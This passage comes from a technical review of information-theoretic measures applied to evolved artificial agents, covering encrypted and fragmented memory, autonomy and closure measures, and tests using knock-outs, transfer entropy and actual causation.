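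The search needs at most 36 tests to find an encrypted pair. Testing all 255 subsets for every feature gives the fragmentation matrix, which has one row per feature and one column per subset. The number of columns doubles with each additional unit, so a complete matrix is practical only for small networks.

Adding a unit to a subset never lowers its information, so the large subsets in the matrix nearly always look informative. The interesting subsets are those that reach the threshold but contain no smaller subset that does. If a feature has several of these, the recorded states alone do not show which one the controller uses. Bohm and colleagues rule out some candidates by checking whether the wiring connects them to the unit they predict.

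### Memory tasks with eight units

Bohm and colleagues applied the method to controllers evolved on two tasks. In the first, n-Back, the agent receives one random bit per step and has to use five outputs to report the bits it received 1, 3, 5, 7 and 8 steps earlier. Of 250 populations of Markov brains, 100 reached a perfect score within 40,000 generations.

In the simplest of the four perfect controllers described, each bit passes along a chain of memory units, so one unit is enough to predict each output. In another, the output with the longest delay depends on two units, neither of which predicts it at all by itself. In a third, one output depends on three units.

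The controller with the encrypted pair delays a bit, x, as follows.

1. Memory unit 6 holds x.
2. One step later, unit 2 has copied x, and unit 6 holds the next input bit, y.
3. After another step, unit 7 holds x XOR y, which is 1 if the two bits differ, and unit 2 holds y.
4. The output then combines units 7 and 2. Because (x XOR y) XOR y = x, the original bit reappears.

A probe of single units would detect x at the first two steps and at the output, but not at the third step. Copying x from unit to unit would achieve the same delay, so the encryption has no obvious benefit, yet Bohm and colleagues write that such cycles of encryption and decryption were not rare. One controller used them even though each of its outputs could be predicted from a single unit, so testing only the outputs would have missed the encryption.

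These results describe controllers at the end of their lines of descent. Bohm and colleagues did not measure fragmentation in the ancestors, so it is unclear whether fragmentation rises as a lineage adapts. They report that the one-step delay evolves first and that longer delays build on existing circuits.

Their second task is a harder version of block catching. The agent must catch blocks two squares wide, avoid blocks four squares wide, and catch blocks three squares wide only if they are moving right. Bohm and colleagues looked for features such as size, direction and whether to catch the block, both over whole trials and in the last quarter of each trial.

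Even in the last quarter, all eight memory units of perfect controllers together did not fully predict many of these features, so encryption cannot be the explanation. Bohm and colleagues suggest that the agent may stop storing the block's size once it has chosen a response, or that the agent's position relative to the block may serve as a memory outside the controller. In the simplest controller, one memory unit drives the motors late in the trial, and the sensors no longer affect them. An agent can therefore respond correctly to a feature it no longer stores.

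Bohm and colleagues also drew diagrams of information flow, with arrows to each unit from the units whose states one step earlier predict its state. The diagrams were simpler for the last quarter of the trial than for the whole trial. They interpret this as a change from working out what the block is to carrying out a decision. This interpretation is plausible, but part of the difference comes from the method. A subset of units that perfectly predicts a unit throughout the trial also predicts it in the last quarter, so the smallest sufficient subset for the last quarter cannot be larger than the one for the whole trial.

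### Three architectures under the same training method

Hintze and colleagues (2018) used evolution to train all three architectures, so gradient descent cannot explain the differences they found. Among controllers with a perfect score on the simpler block task, Markov brains had the lowest smearedness, LSTMs were in between and recurrent neural networks had the highest, on both versions of the measure.

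The denser wiring of the neural networks is a likely reason. But Markov brains would also score lower on smearedness if they encrypted more of their information, since encrypted information adds nothing to the score. Hintze and colleagues describe representations in Markov brains as localised and sparse. A matrix that measures units one at a time is not enough to support this description, and Bohm and colleagues found Markov brains in the n-Back task that spread a single output over two or three units. Fragmentation matrices for all three architectures would show whether Markov brains store each feature in fewer units or just in a form that single-unit measurements miss.

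### Evolution and backpropagation in the same network

In *Neuroevolution gives rise to more focused information transfer compared to backpropagation*, Hintze and Adami (2022) isolated the effect of the training method by keeping the architecture and the task fixed. They trained 50 recurrent networks with a genetic algorithm and 50 with backpropagation, which calculates how each weight affects the error and adjusts all the weights together. Each network had four sensors, 16 recurrent units and eight outputs, and all 100 networks reached a perfect score.

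The task was to identify a block that could be large or small, bright or dark, and on the left or the right. Each trial lasted four steps, and the block appeared for two of them, either early, in the middle or late, so a network had to remember a block that appeared early until the trial ended. Unlike in block catching, the network did not move, so its outputs had no effect on what it sensed next.

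Hintze and Adami measured transfer entropy, the information that one unit's present state adds about another unit's next state when the other unit's present state is already known:

TE(i→j) = I(Xᵢ,ₜ : Xⱼ,ₜ₊₁ | Xⱼ,ₜ)

Like mutual information between pairs of units, it is zero from each input of an XOR gate with random inputs.

In *Cryptic information transfer in differently-trained recurrent neural networks* (2020), Hintze and Adami measured transfer entropy only between pairs of units. They found no difference between the training methods, and no correlation between a connection's transfer entropy and how much performance fell when they disturbed its weight. This may have been because groups of units carry the information, so in 2022 they measured transfer entropy from sets of one to 15 units to a single target. For each set size, they sampled 100 sets from every network.

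They still found no significant correlation with importance at any set size. This may be partly because the task has few situations. It has only 24 possible four-step input sequences, and seven binary units can already take 128 states. A large set of units may therefore identify the current situation almost completely, and so predict the target's next state whether or not the connections between them matter.

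As the sets of source units grew, transfer entropy rose more in the evolved networks than in those trained by backpropagation, and disturbing the corresponding weights did less damage. The information per source unit was highest for sets of three units in the evolved networks and sets of two in the backpropagation networks. Hintze and Adami call the evolved networks more "focused" because more information passes per unit, but the term is a little misleading because the information per unit peaks at a larger set in those networks.

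This is the most direct evidence that training affects how a network spreads information, but it covers only one small task and one architecture. The result also depends on how Hintze and Adami converted continuous values to bits. They split each unit's values at the median, which gives every unit the maximum entropy of 1 bit, even if it is nearly constant. In later work they found it inappropriate in most cases to assume maximum entropy, and grouped similar values into two clusters instead.

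Hintze and Adami also suggest that encryption plays no role in recurrent networks, because these networks have difficulty computing XOR. This is a conjecture, since their experiment did not search for encrypted sets. *Estimating the Unique Information of Continuous Variables* (2021) examines recurrent networks trained on a generalised XOR task, and divides the information in each hidden unit into a part the unit carries alone and a part that appears only in combination with others. In some networks, a single unit carried more information alone than in combination, which suggests that networks can solve the same kind of task in different ways. A measure of encryption may therefore vary between runs even when the architecture and training method are fixed.

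Spiking networks, whose units communicate by brief pulses, provide weaker evidence about training. *Task success in trained spiking neural network models* reports that backpropagation through time left the recurrent weights unchanged unless the researchers added constraints. Training instead changed how the networks read out their existing activity, which was enough to solve the task. In a separate experiment, an evolutionary algorithm did change the recurrent weights, but on a different task, so the difference may not be due to the training method.

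### Information relays in deep networks

In *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, Hintze and Adami (2023) looked for the hidden units that pass information from input to output in networks that recognise handwritten digits. These feed-forward networks have no memory, but the question of whether one unit or several carry the information also applies to them.

For a set of hidden units Y_R, with all other hidden units in Y₀, the relay information is

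I_R = I(X_in : X_out : Y_R | Y₀)

where X_in is the correct digit and X_out is the network's answer. The formula measures the information that the input, the output and the chosen units share when the state of the other hidden units is known. In the two-bit example, with the stored bit as both input and output, U has a relay information of 1 bit if the pair is encrypted, because V alone reveals nothing. If both units hold a copy, U has 0 bits, because V already supplies everything.

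A standard network with 20 hidden units has over a million subsets, so Hintze and Adami used a greedy search. It starts with all units in Y_R and repeatedly removes the one whose removal reduces relay information the least. When they compared the result with an exhaustive search, fewer than 0.9% of subsets did as well as or better than the ones selected.

As a control, they trained ten small networks to recognise one digit each, using two hidden units per network, and joined them into one network with 20 hidden units. The method correctly identified the two units responsible for each digit. In the standard network, which had learned all ten digits together, the relay information for each digit was spread over many units without a clear pattern.

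Many units with high relay information in the standard network were not "essential", meaning that moving one of them out of the full set barely lowered the relay information. Hintze and Adami infer that these units store redundant information. By the formula as printed, however, moving one of two identical copies out of the full set lowers relay information from 1 bit to 0, while moving one half of an encrypted pair leaves it at 1 bit. A unit that is not essential therefore carries little information alone, which could indicate encryption rather than redundancy. Knocking out pairs of units as well as single ones would distinguish the two, because losing one of two copies does no harm, while losing either half of an encrypted pair makes the information unreadable.

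Hintze and Adami also write that the result supports their earlier finding that backpropagation smears information over a network, and they cite the 2018 comparison of architectures. But the 2018 networks were all evolved, and the 2023 experiment has no evolved network for comparison. The composite network also shows that backpropagation can produce localised information when the wiring keeps the tasks apart. Together, the two studies suggest that architecture and the way the experimenter divides up the task affect how widely information is spread.

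*Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations* (2025) applies the method to recurrent networks, where hidden units pass information to later time steps as well as to the outputs.

### Robustness depends on the kind of spread

Spreading information over more units can make a network more robust or less. If several units hold copies, the network can lose one without losing the information. If the information is encrypted across units, every additional unit is another point of failure.

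Hintze and colleagues link smearedness to fragility under sensor noise using a regression line through just three points, the averages of the three architectures. A correlation between smearedness and robustness within one architecture would be better evidence that the spread itself is harmful.

In Hintze and Adami's 2022 experiment, the evolved networks coped better with disturbed weights than the networks trained by backpropagation. Hintze and Adami attribute this to redundancy in larger groups of units, but selection could also have produced this robustness directly. The genetic algorithm randomly changed about 1% of a network's weights every generation, so lineages whose networks worked despite such changes were more likely to survive, while backpropagation applied no comparable pressure.

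Bohm and colleagues tested robustness to mutation within each architecture. For every final controller with a perfect score in block catching, they made 100 mutants and calculated the mutants' average score. Controllers with more arrows in their diagrams of information flow lost more performance, both among Markov brains and among evolved recurrent networks. More complex Markov brains may have more genes for mutations to hit, but this cannot fully explain the result, because the recurrent networks all had the same number of weights.

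The arrow count includes connections of every kind, so the test does not distinguish encryption from other complicated circuits. Bohm and colleagues suggest that encrypted information might still help a lineage adapt when its environment changes, but they did not test this.

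## Autonomy measures compared on agents that perform equally well

R and fragmentation describe what a controller stores, while autonomy measures compare how much a controller's own state and its environment each contribute to what it does next. Marstaller and colleagues used a simple version, the uncertainty that remains about the motors when the sensor states one step earlier are known. For the three-bit controller this is 0.5 bits, all of it due to the memory bit. But this version doesn't distinguish memory from noise, since a motor that switched on and off at random would score 1 bit.

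Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, proposed measures that cover the whole controller and the history of its environment. They called them tentative and tried them on simple automata, an agent moving in space, and gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid in Conway's Game of Life.

### Self-determination, information flow and closure

One of their measures, A\*, is the predictive information I(Xₜ₋₁ : Xₜ) of the controller. It can be high just because a regular environment drives the controller through the same states again and again. The other measure, A_m, removes this effect by conditioning on the last m states of the environment, E:

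A_m = I(Xₜ : Xₜ₋₁ | Eₜ₋₁, …, Eₜ₋ₘ)

This measure is how much knowing the controller's previous state improves a prediction of its present state when an observer already knows the environment's recent history. Albantakis numbers the measure by how many past states it includes, while the 2008 definition starts at zero, so her A₁ is the original A₀.

Bertschinger and Olbrich also defined the information flow from the environment, J = I(Xₜ : Eₜ₋₁ | Xₜ₋₁). This is the information that the environment's previous state adds about the controller's current state when the controller's previous state is already known. If J is zero, the controller is informationally closed. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) points out that a controller can be closed even if the environment influences it, as long as the controller's own previous state predicts that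 influence.

A controller with no connection to the world is closed in a trivial way. Non-trivial informational closure, or NTIC, is meant to exclude this case. For one step of history it is

NTIC = I(Xₜ : Eₜ₋₁) − J = A\* − A₁

It is high when the environment's previous state predicts the controller's present state well but adds little to the prediction from the controller's own previous state.

A controller with one memory unit, M, in a world with one bit, E, is enough to show how the four quantities differ.

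| How M gets its next state | A\* | A₁ | J | NTIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies E, which is a new coin flip at each step | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Keeps a random bit it received long ago, while E stays constant | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies E, which alternates between 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flips at every step, and E copies M | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flips only if E is 1 (XOR), and E is a new coin flip at each step | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

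The recorded states are identical in the third and fourth rows, although the environment controls the unit in the third and the unit controls the environment in the fourth. Bertschinger and colleagues recommend A_m if the agent cannot affect its environment, and A\* if it has full control. Most animats are between these two cases because their movements change what they sense next.

An interventional version of the measure resolves the ambiguity if the interaction structure is known. When an experimenter sets M and E independently, A₁ is 0 bits for the unit that copies its environment and 1 bit for the unit that flips by itself.

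The third row also counts against reading NTIC as a sign that a system models its environment. Biehl and Kanai (2020), in *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*, trace this idea to the original work on NTIC, which suggested that NTIC might capture modelling without assuming explicit representations. Unlike R, NTIC needs no list of relevant features. But a unit that only copies an alternating signal gets the maximum value, even though it would stop alternating as soon as the signal did.

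### When neither side determines the outcome

Interventions don't help in the XOR case because only M and E together determine the next state, so neither makes a separate contribution.

*Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with partial information decomposition, which divides the information about the next state into what only the agent's state provides (unique to the agent), what only the environment provides (unique to the environment), what either one provides (shared) and what only the two together provide (synergistic). A₁ is the agent's unique information plus the synergistic information, A\* is the agent's unique information plus the shared information, and NTIC is the shared information minus the synergistic information.

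An NTIC of zero can therefore mean that there is no shared or synergistic information, or that there are equal amounts of both. Ingel and colleagues lean towards counting only the unique information as autonomy. However, researchers have proposed several ways of computing the unique, shared and synergistic parts and have not agreed on one.

Krakauer and colleagues are inconsistent about synergy. They first note that synergy makes A\* smaller than A₁, which makes NTIC negative. Later they expect NTIC to be high when an individual and its environment have complex synergistic relationships, and suggest NTIC as a measure for colonies. The formula supports the first statement.

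### Autonomy from prediction errors

Seth (2010), in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, uses regression instead of entropies, which makes the calculation easier for continuous recordings. An experimenter fits two linear models of a variable. One predicts it from the past of external variables alone, and the other also uses the variable's own past. G-autonomy compares their prediction errors:

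G = ln(error variance without its own past / error variance with its own past)

If including the variable's own past reduces the error variance from 4 to 1, G is ln 4, or about 1.39. For normally distributed variables, G is twice a conditional mutual information of the same kind as A_m, measured in nats rather than bits. But linear regression detects no dependence in the XOR case, and if the second model predicts perfectly, the formula divides by zero. G-autonomy is therefore better suited to noisy, continuous signals than to deterministic logic gates.

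In Seth's simulation of predation, evolutionary adaptation raised G-autonomy. But the agents' skill and internal organisation changed together, as in the lineage studies of Φ, so either change could explain the rise.

### What longer histories remove

Albantakis uses the sensors in place of the full environment, so the system is the hidden units and motors. If all gates are deterministic, the previous state of the controller and its sensors leaves no uncertainty about the next state. A_m then reduces to the uncertainty about the hidden units and motors given the last m sensor states. Including an earlier sensor state cannot increase this uncertainty.

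Suppose a sensor shows a random bit at step 0 and stays off afterwards, while a memory unit copies the bit and keeps it. At step 5, the four preceding readings come from steps 1 to 4 and carry no information about the bit, so A₄ is 1 bit. For the same controller, A₅ is 0 because it also includes the reading from step 0, which determines the memory.

Like R, A_m conditioned on the full history of readings is zero for a deterministic controller that starts every trial in the same state, however complex the controller is.

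Only random starting states or random gates can keep A_m above zero. If a noisy gate sets a memory unit to 0 or 1 with equal probability at the start of the trial, and the unit keeps that value, A_m remains 1 bit for any length of history. With a long enough history, an agent that stores this useless random bit therefore has a higher A_m than a deterministic agent, however much the deterministic agent has learned about its world.

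### Ninety-seven agents that complete the path

Albantakis compared these measures with others from network theory, causal analysis and dynamical systems theory. Her agents earn a point for every square they visit on a winding path and lose a quarter of a point for every step off it. Symbols at the turns show whether to go left or right. An agent that reaches the goal early also earns points for the remaining time.

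She evolved agents 50 times in each of three conditions. In the first, the same symbol always means left, so an agent can respond to it directly. In the second, the meanings of two symbols change at random between trials, and the agent has to find out what each one means and remember it. The third has four symbols with random meanings. All agents had at most four hidden units and deterministic gates, and their motors could not feed back into the controller.

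| | Fixed meanings | Two symbols, random meanings | Four symbols, random meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generations | 50,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Available sensors | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Agents that completed every path | 50 of 50 | 31 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| Mean number of connected hidden units | 1.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Albantakis analysed only the 97 agents that completed every training path, all of which also completed two new paths. Success therefore cannot explain why agents on the same task differ on a measure. Wide variation within a condition reflects how individual agents solve the task, whereas a measure that is nearly constant within a condition but changes between conditions probably reflects what the task requires.

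The comparison doesn't control for behaviour, though. Some agents with random symbols may have completed the paths by trial and error, which takes extra steps, rather than by learning what the symbols meant. Two of the 16 successful agents in the four-symbol condition had no working symbol sensor. Some of the variation within a condition could therefore come from differences in the agents' behaviour, as well as in how their controllers produce it.

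### A steady bit and a wide spread

With four steps of history, A₄ was close to 0 bits for agents with fixed symbols and about 1 bit for agents in both conditions with random symbols. It varied very little among agents in the same condition. In the two-symbol condition, the bit probably records which symbol means left. None of the successful agents in the four-symbol condition used both of the sensors needed to tell all four symbols apart, which would explain why they stored no more information than agents with two symbols.

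Agents with fixed symbols also had hidden units that fed back to themselves, but their A₄ was near zero because the last four sensor readings almost fully determined the states of these units. A₄ was therefore a good indicator of the need for memory, but it gave almost no information about the circuits that provided that memory.

Other measures varied much more among agents with the same task:

- The interventional version of A₄ was higher with random symbols but differed widely among agents in each condition.
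- Φ, in IIT 3.0, was zero for every agent without loops between hidden units, and such agents evolved in all three conditions. Among the rest, it was highest in the two-symbol condition.
- The share of an action's causes that lay in the hidden units varied widely in all three conditions.

To calculate this last share, Albantakis identifies which unit states directly caused each motor state and how strongly. She then divides the credit among them using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could join. If the motor of the three-bit controller turns on because sensor and memory were both on, each gets half the credit, so the hidden share is 50%.

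The hidden share did not correlate with any of the other autonomy measures. One agent with fixed symbols had a high hidden share even though its Φ was zero and its interventional A₄ was low. This can happen because the share counts only the causes one step before the action, so an action is attributed entirely to a hidden unit even if that unit only relays a sensor reading to a motor. Tracing the causes further back would show that the signal came from outside the agent.

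NTIC and J differed little between conditions and showed no clear relation to Φ, although all three are meant to indicate how closed a system is to its environment. They describe different kinds of closure. For example, two units that each copy their own previous state are informationally closed but have a Φ of zero.

Across all 97 agents, A₄ and A\* had a correlation of 0.85, but A₄ hardly varies within conditions, so most of this correlation must come from the difference between tasks with and without memory. Krakauer and colleagues show that neither A\* nor A₁ can fall when a system gains units from its environment. Larger controllers can therefore reach higher values, and the agents with random symbols had more hidden units.

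### What imposed states add

Albantakis uses "effective information" here to mean the mutual information between successive states of the whole system, rather than of a partition of it, when the experimenter imposes all present states equally often. In the three-bit controller, the four imposed combinations of sensor and memory lead to three different next states, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The effective information is therefore 1.5 bits.

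Albantakis interprets this quantity as the constraint that a system exerts on itself, independent of its environment, but she includes the sensors in the system. In the example, the sensor contributes 1 of the 1.5 bits and the memory only 0.5. A pure reflex, in which a motor copies a sensor, has 1 bit of effective information.

The same problem affects her interventional A₄. She notes that with one step of history it equals effective information, which can be true only if the measure sets the sensors to random values without subtracting what those values determine. So the two versions of A₄ differ in more than whether they use recorded or imposed states. Part of the wide spread may reflect how many sensors an agent uses. Only 10 of the 50 agents with fixed symbols used all four, compared with 21 of the 31 successful agents in the two-symbol condition.

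A comparison of the agents' dynamics is easier to interpret. Albantakis used Lempel–Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct patterns in a sequence. She calculated it for the agents' activity during the task, and again after setting the controller to each possible state and holding the sensors constant. The order of the three conditions reversed, with the two-symbol condition lowest during the task and highest after the interventions. The varied activity of agents with fixed symbols thus came almost entirely from their changing sensor readings.

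### How much predictive information comes from the environment

*Sources of predictive information in dynamical neural networks* (Candadai and Izquierdo, 2020) compares networks that differ in competence or in what drives what. It uses "predictive information" in yet another sense, to mean the information that present neural activity carries about a future stimulus.

In the first group, 100 evolved networks of three neurons generated rhythms and drove a simulated environment without receiving any input from it. In the second, 100 random networks received a recording of that environment's signal but could not affect it. Both groups carried similar amounts of information about the next stimulus, although that information originated in the network in the first group and in the environment in the second.

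Candadai and Izquierdo traced the network's information about the next stimulus back to past neural activity, the past stimulus or both, at each moment of a trial. They could identify the source only briefly at the start, before the network and environment synchronised. After that, each predicted the next stimulus equally well and the information was shared between them, so averaging over the whole trial hides where it first came from.

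In a second experiment, a network receives a number as a cue, then no input for a delay, then a second number, and has to report whether the second is one higher or one lower than the first. Since the cue narrows the second number down to two values, any network that registers the cue carries information about the second number. One hundred random networks, which could not do the task, carried about as much predictive information as 100 evolved ones. All of the information about the second number that they picked up during the cue came from the environment.

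The amount of predictive information also depended on how the experimenters chose the numbers. When the second number could take nine values instead of two, predictive information during the cue fell significantly, but the evolved networks still solved the task without further training. A high value may therefore indicate a predictable world rather than a capable agent.

The two groups differed only in the delay, by the end of which the random networks had largely lost the information and the evolved networks still had it. The experiments did not test the case most relevant to animats, in which an agent's actions change its later input. Candadai and Izquierdo acknowledge that their method would need further development to handle this case, because it requires either the stimuli or the neural activity to have a fixed distribution.

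### Whether remembered input counts as autonomy

If A_m's history reaches back to the cue, A_m removes the information that the evolved networks kept through the delay. Whether this is a flaw depends on what autonomy is supposed to mean.

Bertschinger and colleagues start from the idea that an autonomous system determines itself and is not controlled by external factors. This is a good reason to discount memory, because a robot that receives an instruction in the morning and carries it out in the afternoon is no more self-governing than one that receives it in the afternoon. Likewise, in the path-following task, the experimenter chose the remembered bit at random for each trial. Even so, Bertschinger (2009), in a research summary also titled *Autonomy*, reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory.

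Albantakis argues that memory frees an agent from its immediate surroundings. She accepts that discounting memory may make sense for some aspects of autonomy, but rejects discounting it altogether. Ingel and colleagues take a similar view. They condition only on the environment's current state, and treat an agent that relies on its memory when it cannot see the relevant signal as more autonomous than one that reacts to what it observes.

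The objection to discounting all remembered input is strong, because every deterministic agent with a fixed starting state then scores zero on the measure. The score also doesn't reflect what an agent does with its input. An agent that stores a raw reading and one that combines twenty readings into a useful conclusion both score zero, because the input history determines the result in both cases.

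But a measure that counts all memory would rate an agent as more autonomous for storing an irrelevant sensor reading, even if the reading never affects its behavior. The hidden units' share of an action's causes avoids this problem because it includes only states that contribute to the action, but it also counts units that simply relay signals.

Part of the disagreement arises because the two sides are asking different questions. With a short history, A_m measures how much the present environment controls the agent, while with a long history it measures whether the agent's states originated outside it. Researchers could calculate A_m for every history length instead of choosing one. In a deterministic agent, the length at which A_m drops to zero would show how long the agent can act on something it no longer senses.

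## Interventions that disable units, trace causes or select for the measure

The autonomy measures can show how long an agent keeps information it no longer senses, but not whether the agent would do worse without it. A measure can also correlate with fitness as a by-product, for example because fit animats see more of the maze. Testing whether a quantity matters requires changing something and observing the result. Researchers have disabled parts of finished controllers, imposed states on them to work out what caused a particular action, and rewarded agents for the measure itself during evolution.

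### Knocking out gates and units

In a knock-out, the experimenter disables one unit or gate and runs the task again. If the score falls, the agent needed that part to reach its original score.

How much performance falls depends on how the experimenter disables the part. Suppose a memory unit is on 90% of the time, and the agent makes a mistake whenever the unit has the wrong value. Holding the unit off causes mistakes 90% of the time, replacing its value with random bits 50%, and holding it on 10%. In a Markov brain that clears its units at every step, removing a gate has the same effect as holding its outputs off, unless another gate writes to the same units.

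Ali Tehrani-Saleh and Christoph Adami used gate knock-outs in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* They evolved 100 populations of Markov brains with deterministic two-input gates for each of two tasks. In motion detection, the controller receives two consecutive sensor readings and has to report whether a stimulus moved in one direction, the other or not at all. In sound localisation, a signal reaches two "ears" at slightly different times, and the controller has to identify which of five directions it came from.

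| | Motion detection | Sound localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Populations with a perfect controller | 98 | 71 |
| Mean number of gates | 7.92 | 9.14 |
| Mean number of essential gates | 5.23 | 7.13 |

A gate counts as essential if removing it lowers fitness. Removing a useful gate may leave fitness unchanged, because another gate can do the same job. The best maze controller of 2011, which stores the door signal in one hidden unit, had two redundant pairs among its nine working gates. Knocking out one gate at a time would probably make all four of those gates look dispensable.

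Parts that work only in combination cause the opposite problem. Suppose an agent must answer yes or no, and guessing is right half the time.

| How units U and V store the answer | Score without U | Score without V | Score without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each holds a copy, and either is enough | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| The answer is U XOR V | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the first row, neither unit seems to matter. In the second, each unit seems responsible for the whole performance, so adding the two losses counts that performance twice. Knocking out pairs of units resolves both cases, but the number of combinations to test grows as quickly as it does in the search for encrypted memories.

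A knock-out is good evidence that an agent uses a part, but it doesn't show what the part does. Removing a gate that relays a signal to a motor can be as damaging as removing a memory. Knock-outs are also a poor test of measures of the whole network. Cutting a feedback loop may lower both Φ and fitness, but the cut also destroys whatever the loop was computing. To isolate the effect of Φ, one would have to change it while leaving the agent's behaviour intact.

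### Testing transfer entropy on known circuits

Neuroscientists cannot disable every neuron in turn, so they often have to infer influence from recordings. One of the most widely used measures for this is transfer entropy, the information that one unit's past gives about another's next state beyond that in the other's own past. For a Markov brain, one step of history is enough to calculate it.

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami calculated transfer entropy for all 16 gates with two binary inputs, assuming that the inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Transfer entropy does not account for all of the output's entropy in any of the ten gates that depend on both inputs.

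| Gate | Entropy of the output | From X | From Y | Unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| XOR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If a unit feeds back to itself, the total information is correct but is divided unevenly between the unit's own past and its input. For example, when a unit's next state is the XOR of its present state and an outside input, the two contribute equally, but the transfer entropy from the input is 1 bit and the information from the unit's own past is 0.

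Transfer entropy can also indicate an influence that doesn't exist. Suppose the world repeatedly sets a sensor to 0, 0, 1, and a motor copies the sensor one step later without affecting the world. When the sensor is 0, its next value could be 0 or 1, but you can tell which from the motor, because it holds the sensor's previous value. Since the sensor is 0 two-thirds of the time, the transfer entropy from motor to sensor is 0.67 bits, although no signal travels in that direction. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami measured transfer entropy for such impossible backward influences in their recordings, and say that periodic signals can produce it.

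They estimated the error in evolved circuits by adding up the values for the essential gates. By this estimate, transfer entropy would miss 1.33 bits per controller in motion detection and 2.39 bits in sound localisation. The sound circuits have more essential gates, which explains part of the difference, but their error per gate is also higher, at 0.34 bits against 0.25. They describe these totals as lower bounds, which isn't strictly correct because the inputs to a gate in a working circuit may be correlated. For example, if the two inputs of an XOR gate always agree, its output never changes, so there is no information to miss.

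For a more direct test, they recorded every unit during all possible trials and calculated transfer entropy between every pair. They compared the results with a map of true influences worked out from the wiring and gate logic. The map leaves out connections that never affect a unit's state.

| Mean per controller | Motion detection | Sound localisation |
|---|---|---|
| True influences detected | 13.1 | 21.5 |
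| Share of true influences detected | 69.8% | 80.9% |
| False alarms | 15.2 | 34.4 |
| Share of absent influences reported as present | 6.4% | 15.0% |

More than half of the influences that transfer entropy indicated were false, about 54% in motion detection and 62% in sound localisation. The false-alarm rates look low because most pairs of units have no influence on each other. These figures count any transfer entropy above zero as an influence. A higher threshold removes some false alarms but also misses some true influences.

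The conditions were close to ideal, with noise-free units, complete recordings and a known length of history. Recordings from animals have none of these advantages, so a diagram of information flow based on pairwise transfer entropy is weak evidence about how a circuit works. Even a correct arrow does not show that the agent needs the connection. When Hintze and Adami disturbed the weights of trained recurrent networks, the damage did not correlate with transfer entropy.

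### What caused a particular action

A knock-out gives an average over many situations, but an agent may make the same movement for different reasons at different times. Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, looked for the causes of individual movements. They used a method called actual causation, which works backwards from what happened:

1. The experimenter takes the state of a motor and lists every set of sensors and hidden units, in the states they had one step earlier, as a possible cause.
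2. For each set, a program calculates how much more probable its state becomes once the motor's state is known. The calculation uses imposed states, so all earlier states start out equally likely. The causal strength, α, is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.
3. The set with the highest α is the actual cause.

The two motors together can have a cause of their own if their joint state carries more information about the past than the two states do separately.

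In the three-bit controller from the start of the report, the motor turns on only if the sensor and memory were both on. If the motor is on, the probability of that earlier state rises from 1/4 to 1, so the sensor and memory together are the cause, with an α of 2 bits. If the sensor was on and the memory was off, the motor is off and the memory is the cause. The probability that the memory was off rises from 1/2 to 2/3, which gives an α of 0.415 bits, and including the sensor does not increase α. If the sensor was off and the memory was on, the motor is also off, but the sensor is the cause.

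Actual causation avoids several of the errors described above, as three small circuits show. In each circuit, the signals are random bits that change at every step, and Z is the output.

| Circuit | Transfer entropy from U to Z | Effect of silencing U | Actual cause of Z being on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z is U XOR V | 0 | Z is wrong half the time | U and V together, 1 bit |
| Z is U OR V, and U and V always hold the same bit | 1 bit | None | U and V tie, 0.415 bits each |
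| Z copies V, and U holds the same bit but has no connection to Z | 1 bit | None | V, 1 bit |

The method's drawback is that it requires the full transition probability matrix, whereas transfer entropy needs only recordings and a knock-out needs only a way to disable a part.

### Following the causes back in time

A hidden unit may only relay a sensor reading, so Juel and colleagues also traced the causes of each cause, stopping when only sensors remained or they had gone back 15 steps. At each step, they combined all the units that appeared in any cause and looked for the causes of that combined state.

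Fifty populations evolved in each of three versions of the block-catching game: the baseline with two sensors, the same task with one sensor, and a harder task with four block sizes. Nearly all populations reached 80% fitness in the baseline and the harder task, but only 11 did with one sensor, and the main comparisons use those 11.

They divide the credit by splitting each α equally among the units in the cause. In one of their examples, a sensor and a hidden unit cause the state of one motor, with an α of 1.415 bits. The same sensor and two other hidden units cause both the state of the second motor and the joint state of the two motors, with an α of 0.415 bits for each. The hidden units therefore receive 1.26 of the total 2.25 bits, or 56%. This equal split is a convention, because part of a cause is not itself a cause, and Albantakis later used Shapley values instead.

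Juel and colleagues expected hidden units to contribute more in both harder conditions. For the direct causes of movements, this was true only in the one-sensor condition. In the four-size task, the causal strength of the hidden units was lower than in the baseline, and their share of the total was about the same. The causes included more units, which Juel and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of situations in which the animat has to choose between the same few movements. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

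Some of the increase in the hidden units' share of credit in the one-sensor result may also come simply from having fewer sensors to count. The baseline controller has two sensors and four hidden units, so if credit were assigned to units at random, the hidden units would receive 67% of it. With one sensor, they would receive 80%.

The chains of causes fit the prediction better. They were longer and more varied in both harder conditions, which is consistent with a greater need for memory. Total causal strength was also higher, but this is not independent evidence, because it is summed over every step and tends to grow with the length of the chain. The hidden units' share of the chain was again higher only in the condition with one sensor.

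It is also unclear whether every event in a chain of causes leading to a movement helped to cause the movement, and Juel and colleagues leave the question open. Suppose a sensor determines which of two hidden units turns on, and either unit turns on the motor. The sensor reading caused the hidden unit's state, which caused the movement, but the motor would have turned on whatever the sensor had detected.

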